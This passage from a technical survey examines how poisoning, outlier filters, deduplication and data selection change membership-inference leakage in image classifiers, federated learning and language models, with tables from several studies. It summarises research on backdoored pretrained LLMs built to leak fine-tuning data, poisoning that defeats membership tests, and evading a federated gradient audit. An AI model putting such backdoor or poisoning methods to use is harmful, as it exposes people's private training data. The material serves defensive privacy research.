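| Regularisation | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| DP-SGD | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 66.6 | 69.1 |

Regularisation, DP-SGD and early stopping each removed nearly all of the extra leakage. Chen and colleagues consider regularisation the best compromise because it reduced leakage about as much as DP-SGD but lowered accuracy much less. On poisoned data, early stopping gave the highest accuracy but slightly more leakage.

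With early stopping, models trained on poisoned data were seven percentage points more accurate than models trained on clean data. The poisoning is unlikely to have caused this, so the training runs may have differed in some other way.

None of these countermeasures removes poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues left detection and filtering to future work, and *Truth Serum* mentions such defences but doesn't test them.

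### Removing poison and limiting influence

A filter could reduce this leakage either by removing the poison that makes the target stand out or by limiting the influence of the target itself.

Removing all the poison would return the target to its original level of exposure, but no lower. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a filter that missed just one of the eight poisoned copies would reduce the true positive rate from 59% to about 12%, still well above the 7% without poison.

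A search for duplicates should find exact copies of one image, but EPIC would probably miss them because they are not isolated. EPIC might instead delete the target, which now has an unusual gradient for its class. Poison with correct labels would be harder for a human reviewer to notice. A filter that compares internal representations might still find it, because the representations of the poisoned images lie among those of another class. These predictions are based on how the filters work and would need to be tested.

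*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) measured leakage after removing a backdoor by retraining the model rather than filtering its data. The accuracy of a membership attack on a CIFAR-10 model fell from 61.8% to 56.9%. The paper suggests that the retrained model was less overfitted, so the drop isn't evidence that removing poison reduces leakage.

Limiting each example's influence doesn't require identifying the poisoned ones. *Truth Serum* tested a simple method that scales any loss above a limit down to that limit, which shrinks the example's gradient by the same factor. With a limit of 1, an example to which the model gives a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, so its gradient shrinks to about a fifth.

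The limit worked well against targeted poison. One poisoned copy still increased leakage a little, but further copies made the attack less effective at low false positive rates, because the target example could no longer counteract the poison enough to reveal its presence. But the limit only slightly reduced leakage without poison, and it had no effect on the attack that mislabelled half the data.

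Without poisoning, a limit of 0.001 reduced leakage almost to chance, but accuracy fell from 91% to 87%. Poisoning could still raise the true positive rate by up to three times. DP-SGD's guarantee is stronger because it also covers poisoned datasets.

### Leakage under filters in federated learning

Researchers have directly measured membership leakage in federated learning with a filter that rejects unusual gradients. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies malicious participants who send manipulated updates to find out what data the others hold. The attackers disguise these updates so that a filter may reject honest participants' updates instead.

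Their defence calculates the average angle between each participant's gradient and all the others, discards a fixed number of gradients with the largest average angles, and averages the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct membership guesses in the attack's best round. A passive attacker observes the model without sending manipulated updates. The data are photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL10), facial expressions (FER2013) and hospital records (Texas100).

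| Dataset | Participants' data | New attack, plain averaging | New attack, angle filter | Passive attack, plain averaging | Passive attack, angle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 91.3 | 71.3 | 58.0 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | different | 78.6 | 65.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| STL10 | similar | 90.0 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| STL10 | different | 81.7 | 77.3 | 59.3 | 55.3 |
| FER2013 | similar | 93.3 | 78.6 | 63.0 | 62.6 |
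| FER2013 | different | 95.3 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 68.6 |
| Texas100 | similar | 89.7 | 80.3 | 64.3 | 60.0 |
| Texas100 | different | 89.7 | 85.3 | 61.6 | 59.6 |

The filter always reduced the new attack's accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points, but the attacker still guessed right at least 65% of the time. The passive attack's accuracy changed much less, and in two cases it rose. The larger increase, from 58.0% to 68.6%, occurred when participants had different data. This might be because each remaining participant counts for more in the average after the filter discards others, but a single result could also be chance.

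Rules designed to protect accuracy did not reliably protect privacy. On Texas100, for example, the coordinate-wise median raised the new attack's success from 89.7% to 91.3% with similar data and to 93.0% with different data.

In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) found similar effects for a different kind of leakage, in which a participant tries to reconstruct other participants' images. Krum, the median and two other robust rules made the reconstructions more accurate than plain averaging did, even when the attacker was passive. However, the median made reconstruction harder on FashionMNIST when the attacker reversed the sign of its gradients.

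Part of the reason may be that filtering slows learning, which would keep gradients informative for longer. Yue and colleagues found that reconstruction generally gets harder as a model learns, and with the passive attacker, the robust rules reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 82% to between 59% and 75%.

A passive attacker also submits nothing for a filter to reject. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) distinguishes participants who corrupt a model from those who study it to learn about others' data. It proposes that the server send every participant a secret test batch and check the gradient each one computes on it. The check detected two attacks that alter the model, with no false alarms, but did not reliably detect passive attackers. An attacker can evade it completely by keeping an untouched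 copy of the model for the test. Differential privacy limits what a passive attacker can learn, but on Texas100, DP-SGD either left some leakage or reduced accuracy by about thirty percentage points.

### Poisoning and membership tests on language models

Poisoning can also increase leakage from language models, and the poison need not be in the training data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) tampered with pretrained models, including large language models, so that the models leaked far more about the data a victim later used for fine-tuning. A filter that removes poisoned examples can't help here, because the victim's data contain none. Limiting each example's influence might help, since DP-SGD suppressed the extraction of fine-tuning data in a similar attack on Llama3.1-8B, though it also greatly reduced accuracy. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*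 (2026) describes an attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data itself to extract proprietary data.

Poison can also make membership tests fail. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, poisoned language models' training data so that existing tests did much worse than random guessing. They proved that a test's accuracy trades off against its robustness to such poisoning. A low test score on a poisoned model is therefore weak evidence that the model leaks little about its training data. If a filter removed this kind of poison, measured leakage could rise only because the test worked again.

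## What rejection does to the privacy of the remaining examples

When a filter rejects a clean example before training, the model learns nothing from it and so can reveal little about it. Filters tend to reject unusual examples, which are also the ones on which membership attacks mostly succeed. In experiments on image classifiers, removing these examples reduced leakage much less than one would expect from this overlap, because other examples became exposed. A filter's decisions can also leak information if one person's data affects whether the filter keeps somebody else's.

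### The privacy onion effect

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, measured what happens when a developer removes the most exposed examples and retrains. They began by scoring the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10:

1. They trained 200,000 networks, each on a random half of the images.
2. For every network and every image, a membership attack guessed whether the image was in that network's half. The attack compares the network's output for the image with the outputs of other networks, some trained with the image and some without it.
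3. An image's score was the share of correct guesses.

A score of 90% corresponds to an advantage of 0.8. The researchers then removed the 5,000 images with the highest scores, most of which were atypical or mislabelled, and repeated the procedure on the other 45,000. The new networks were at most two percentage points less accurate.

| Images available for training | Images under attack | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01% |
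|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| All 50,000 | The 45,000 least exposed | 0.1% |
| The 45,000 least exposed | The same 45,000 | 0.6% |

Removing the 5,000 images reduced the rate from 1.5% to 0.6%. It would have fallen to 0.1% if images had no effect on each other's exposure. Carlini and colleagues call this the onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed examples uncovers another. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100.

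At a rate of 1.5%, the attack identifies 750 of the 50,000 members, roughly 705 in the most exposed layer and 45 in the rest. After the removal, it identifies about 270 of the remaining 45,000. The removal therefore reduced total leakage, but while it protected about 705 images, it exposed about 225 others, nearly a third as many.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations:

- **Noisy scores.** Two independent sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
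- **A smaller dataset.** Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 that were hardest to attack, left leakage almost unchanged.
- **Freed capacity.** A network might memorise new images once it no longer has to memorise the old ones. But replacing the removed images with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from CIFAR-100 hardly affected the exposure of the others.
- **Duplicates.** The effect remained after they removed 5,275 duplicate images.
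- **Removing everything at once.** Fifty rounds that each removed 100 images gave almost the same result.

The test with random removals suggests that a filter's false positives should do little to expose other examples if they were spread randomly over the data. The risk comes when most of the false positives are outliers.

### Why removing outliers exposes their neighbours

A membership attack works when a model behaves differently depending on whether it trained on an example. Suppose a dataset contains three photographs of kiwis, two very unusual and one more ordinary. A model trained without the ordinary one can still learn from the other two, and might label the ordinary photograph correctly 85% of the time, compared with 98% for a model trained on all three. This 13-point gap gives an attacker little evidence of whether the model trained on that photograph.

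If a filter rejects the two unusual photographs, the ordinary one is the only kiwi left in the training set. A model trained without it might now classify it correctly only 30% of the time, because the other two are no longer there to learn from. The accuracy gap between models trained with and without it grows to 68 points, which makes its membership easier to detect.

To test this explanation, Carlini and colleagues looked for the images that masked a given target. For every other image, they measured how accurate the attack on the target was among networks trained without that image. They then removed the 25 images whose absence helped the attack most. The table gives the average advantage over ten targets of each kind. The second-layer targets are the images whose exposure rose most in the main experiment, excluding those with duplicates.

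| Targets | Images removed | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer | All 5,000 of the first layer | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Second layer | 25 per target | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Random images | 25 per target | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Images that were almost safe | 25 per target | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For the second layer, removing 25 well-chosen images produced 56% of the increase that came from removing all 5,000. Masking is therefore mostly local. The CIFAR-100 images provided none because they were too different from the CIFAR-10 images to act as neighbours.

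Duplicates mask each other especially well. For the five images that deduplication exposed most, removing one or two copies raised the attacker's advantage by an average of 42 percentage points. But adding copies doesn't protect an example. If the copies are present only when the original is, the attacker has to distinguish two copies from none, which is easier than one from none.

Carlini and colleagues ranked images by how well the attack worked on them, whereas a gradient filter ranks examples by their gradients. The two rankings probably overlap, since examples with unusual gradients are easier to identify as training data, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a poison filter. If the result also holds for gradient filters, rejecting half of the texts in a rare dialect would make the other half easier to identify. A filter that leaves an example out of one update and uses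 it again later should do less harm, because the example can still make similar ones harder to identify.

The onion effect also makes privacy tests less reliable. A membership test on a model trained with all the data doesn't show how exposed the same people will be after filtering, so a developer would have to test the retrained model. Deletion requests cause the same problem. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could choose which other examples to have deleted to expose a particular person.

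### Removing three layers

Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Generalization Techniques*, went further and removed three layers of 5,000 images, or 30% of the training set in total, retraining after each removal. The table gives the accuracy and the AUC of the membership attack for their best models on the full data.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
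| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.3 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | private, ε = 8 | 81.1 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 91.1 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | private, ε = 8 | 83.8 | 0.56 |

Removing layers lowered accuracy, while the AUC stayed the same or dropped slightly, with or without differential privacy. It also tended to make the models more biased on versions of the datasets in which colour was misleadingly linked to certain classes.

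Hassanpour and colleagues conclude that their results confirm the onion effect, but their evidence is fairly weak. An AUC can hide changes among the few most exposed examples. They also didn't compare the remaining images' AUC before and after each removal, as Carlini and colleagues did to separate expected from observed leakage. They removed the images that the attack most confidently labeled as members, but some of these may have been easy images that a model classifies confidently whether or not it has trained on them.

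### Leakage from selecting training data

Recent studies of discarding data to save computation are also relevant to filtering. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) tested models trained on a subset of 20,000 examples, about 40% of the data. One selection method prioritises examples that a model repeatedly learns and then forgets. It kept 74% of the mislabelled examples, compared with about 40% under random selection, and leakage was significantly higher.

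A poison filter would probably reject many of those mislabelled examples. But the paper also found that some examples that leaked very little from a model trained on all the data leaked much more from one trained on the subset. We would expect this from the onion effect if the selection had removed their neighbours.

In *CoLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker can also identify people whose data the developer collected and then discarded. They call this selection participation. It can be sensitive even if the model never trained on the data, for example when the candidates came from HIV screening or recruitment for a clinical trial. Someone who learns that a record was collected but rejected may also infer something about its contents.

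Their attack assumes that the selection method and the share of data it keeps are public. It applies the method to many overlapping sets of examples and counts how often the method picks each example. The table gives the attack's AUC for image models, averaged over nine selection methods. For comparison, it also includes the attack that Carlini and colleagues used.

| Share of data kept | What the attacker infers | AUC, older attack | AUC, new attack |
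|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | used for training | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 20% | collected at all | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 40% | collected at all | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Li and colleagues also report that an attacker who didn't know how the developer had selected the data could infer whether an example had taken part in the selection, with an AUC above 0.80 on Pythia-160M, a small language model.

The results on collected data need independent confirmation. The image attack computes its score only from what the selection method picks, not from the trained model's output. Part of its success may therefore come from a difference between the collected data and the outside data used for comparison, rather than from leakage through the model. The selection methods were also designed to find useful training examples, not to detect poison.

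### How one person's data can change a filter's decisions

When gradients are clipped to norm 1, DP-SGD's privacy guarantee assumes that one person's data can change the sum of the gradients by at most 1. A filter can break this limit if its threshold depends on the data.

Suppose a filter rejects every gradient whose norm is more than twice the batch average, and the code clips the rest to norm 1. A batch contains eight gradients of norm 1 and two of norm 3. The average norm is 1.4, so the threshold is 2.8 and the filter rejects the two larger gradients. If one more person joins with a gradient of norm 3, the average rises to about 1.55 and the threshold to about 3.09, so the filter accepts all three larger gradients. If those three point the same way, adding just one person changes the sum of the clipped gradients by 3.

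In general, if a person's gradient is included and their presence also changes the decision on k others, the sum can change by up to 1 + k. In this example, k is 2. A person can affect the sum even if the filter rejects their own gradient. A gradient with a norm of 4 would raise the threshold to 3.27 and be rejected, but the other two would still pass.

The size of k depends on the filter:

- A rule that always removes the single highest-scoring example has a k of at most 1 if each score depends only on its own example, because a newcomer can at most take another example's place.
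- In EPIC, one new neighbour can save an isolated example from deletion. It can also change the choice of medoids and therefore affect many other examples.
- A rule that skips a whole batch when its gradient is too long can have a k as large as the rest of the batch. In a batch of 100, one person could cause the rule to discard the other 99.

### Leaks through deduplication and poison filters

In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed that such dependencies can be exploited by attackers who can add data before training, know which filter the developer uses and can query the finished model. Whether the filter keeps the attacker's data depends on whether the target is present, so the attacker can learn about the target by checking whether their own data was kept.

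The clearest results concern deduplication, which developers often use to reduce memorisation. On CIFAR-10, researchers measured how many members their best attack identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Treatment of duplicates | True positive rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Remove all copies | 99.6 |
| Keep one of several exact copies | 45.6 |
| Keep one of several near-copies | 96.0 |

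An attack that added no data found only about 6% of members, whether or not the developer removed duplicates. Deduplication did little harm by itself, but it made an attacker who could add data far more powerful. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend it because duplicated data are a serious privacy risk.

The researchers found a similar leak in FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning that reduces the weight of participants whose updates are too similar. Attackers who joined the training could tell with 85% accuracy whether a particular participant was present. A strong attacker who didn't use the filter's reaction reached 67.5%. The test was small, with five participants besides the attacker and two possible targets. The researchers also report that Activation Clustering, one of the defences tested alongside EPIC, is vulnerable to similar attacks.

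FoolsGold flags updates that are too similar to each other, whereas most gradient filters flag updates that are too different from the rest. Both compare different people's data, so attackers might find a similar leak in outlier filters, but Debenedetti and colleagues didn't test EPIC, Sever or GradSentry.

Adding DP-SGD after such a filter doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, the researchers removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and then trained with DP-SGD. They had arranged the data so that one example's presence decided whether 256 others stayed in the training set. The table compares the ε that the usual accounting gives with the lowest ε consistent with their attack's success.

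| ε according to DP-SGD | Actual ε, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

Ignoring δ, an ε of 1 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 7.5 by a factor of about 1,800. DP-SGD worked correctly, but its guarantee applied to the filtered data, not to the data the developer had collected.

### Rejection rules that keep a privacy guarantee

A developer can reject examples without losing the guarantee. A valid guarantee holds whatever other examples are in the dataset, so it also limits the damage from the onion effect. Removing an example's neighbours may expose it more, but never beyond the stated bound.

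The simplest method is to judge each example on its own against a threshold fixed in advance, without looking at the private data. If the rule rejects any example whose gradient norm exceeds 5, a new person can't affect the decision on anyone else in that step, so k is 0. GradSentry would meet these conditions with its fixed threshold of 0.7 if the model computing the scores has not trained on the data. Its usual threshold would not, because it is set from the scores themselves, at the valley between two peaks. A fixed threshold for a whole batch isn't enough either, because one long gradient can still make the rule reject everybody else's.

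Another option is to compute the threshold from the data with added noise, and to count this as part of the privacy loss. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a correct guarantee has to cover both the filter and the training. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, give a formula for the loss from adding normally distributed noise to a sum. If a person contributes a vector of norm r and the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the loss is

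ρ = α · r² / (2σ²)

This is a Rényi privacy loss, which measures how much the possible results differ with and without the person. A larger α gives more weight to rare but very revealing results. Losses from successive steps add up, and a standard formula converts the total into ε and δ.

For example, the developer could set the threshold privately by counting the gradients longer than 5, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10, and basing the threshold on the noisy count. One person changes the count by at most 1, so the privacy loss is 0.005α. A training step with clipping at 1 and σ = 2 has a loss of up to 0.125α, or 25 times as much. A private threshold can therefore add little privacy loss, but the noise makes it less precise, especially in a small batch. If a hidden dependency lets one person change the gradient sum by 3 instead of 1, the loss is nine times the calculated value.

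Feldman and Zrnic use the same formula for a rule that drops each example once it has used up its own privacy budget. The usual accounting treats every example's gradient as having the maximum norm at every step, while individual accounting uses the actual norms after clipping, which are often much smaller.

Suppose α = 2, σ = 2 and the clipping norm is 1, so each privacy loss is a quarter of the squared gradient norm. Every example has a privacy budget of 0.5.

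| Step | Common example: norm | Loss | Total | Rare example: norm | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

At step 3, the rare example would exceed its budget, so the rule excludes it before computing the update. The common example could take part in another 29 steps if its norm stayed at 0.2. The usual accounting would count 0.25 per step against every example's budget, so training would end after two steps. This budget corresponds to an ε of about 3.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

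Dropping the rare example doesn't leak information about the others, because the decision depends only on its own gradients and on noisy updates that the guarantee already covers. Given the same earlier updates, adding or removing one person doesn't change whether anyone else is dropped. Feldman and Zrnic explain that this would no longer hold if the rule measured each person's privacy loss relative to the actual rest of the dataset. Each person's total loss would then depend on other people's data, and someone's presence could still leak after the rule had dropped them. The totals are sensitive, so a developer may show each person only their own.

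Feldman and Zrnic propose a gentler version for gradient descent that shrinks an example's last gradient to fit the remaining budget. At step 3, the rare example would contribute a gradient of norm 0.44 instead of 0.8 and then drop out. Their version uses the whole dataset at every step instead of random batches. *S-BDT* (2023) applies the same kind of individual budget to boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees into one model.

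Examples with long gradients, which include both poisoned and rare ones, use up their budgets first. Unlike an outlier filter, the rule lets every example contribute until its budget runs out. But the gradients of the rare digit in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment stayed long throughout training under DP-SGD, and such examples would run out of budget before the model had learned them. The rule is also a limited defence against poisoning, because each poisoned example has its own budget and an attacker can add more examples.
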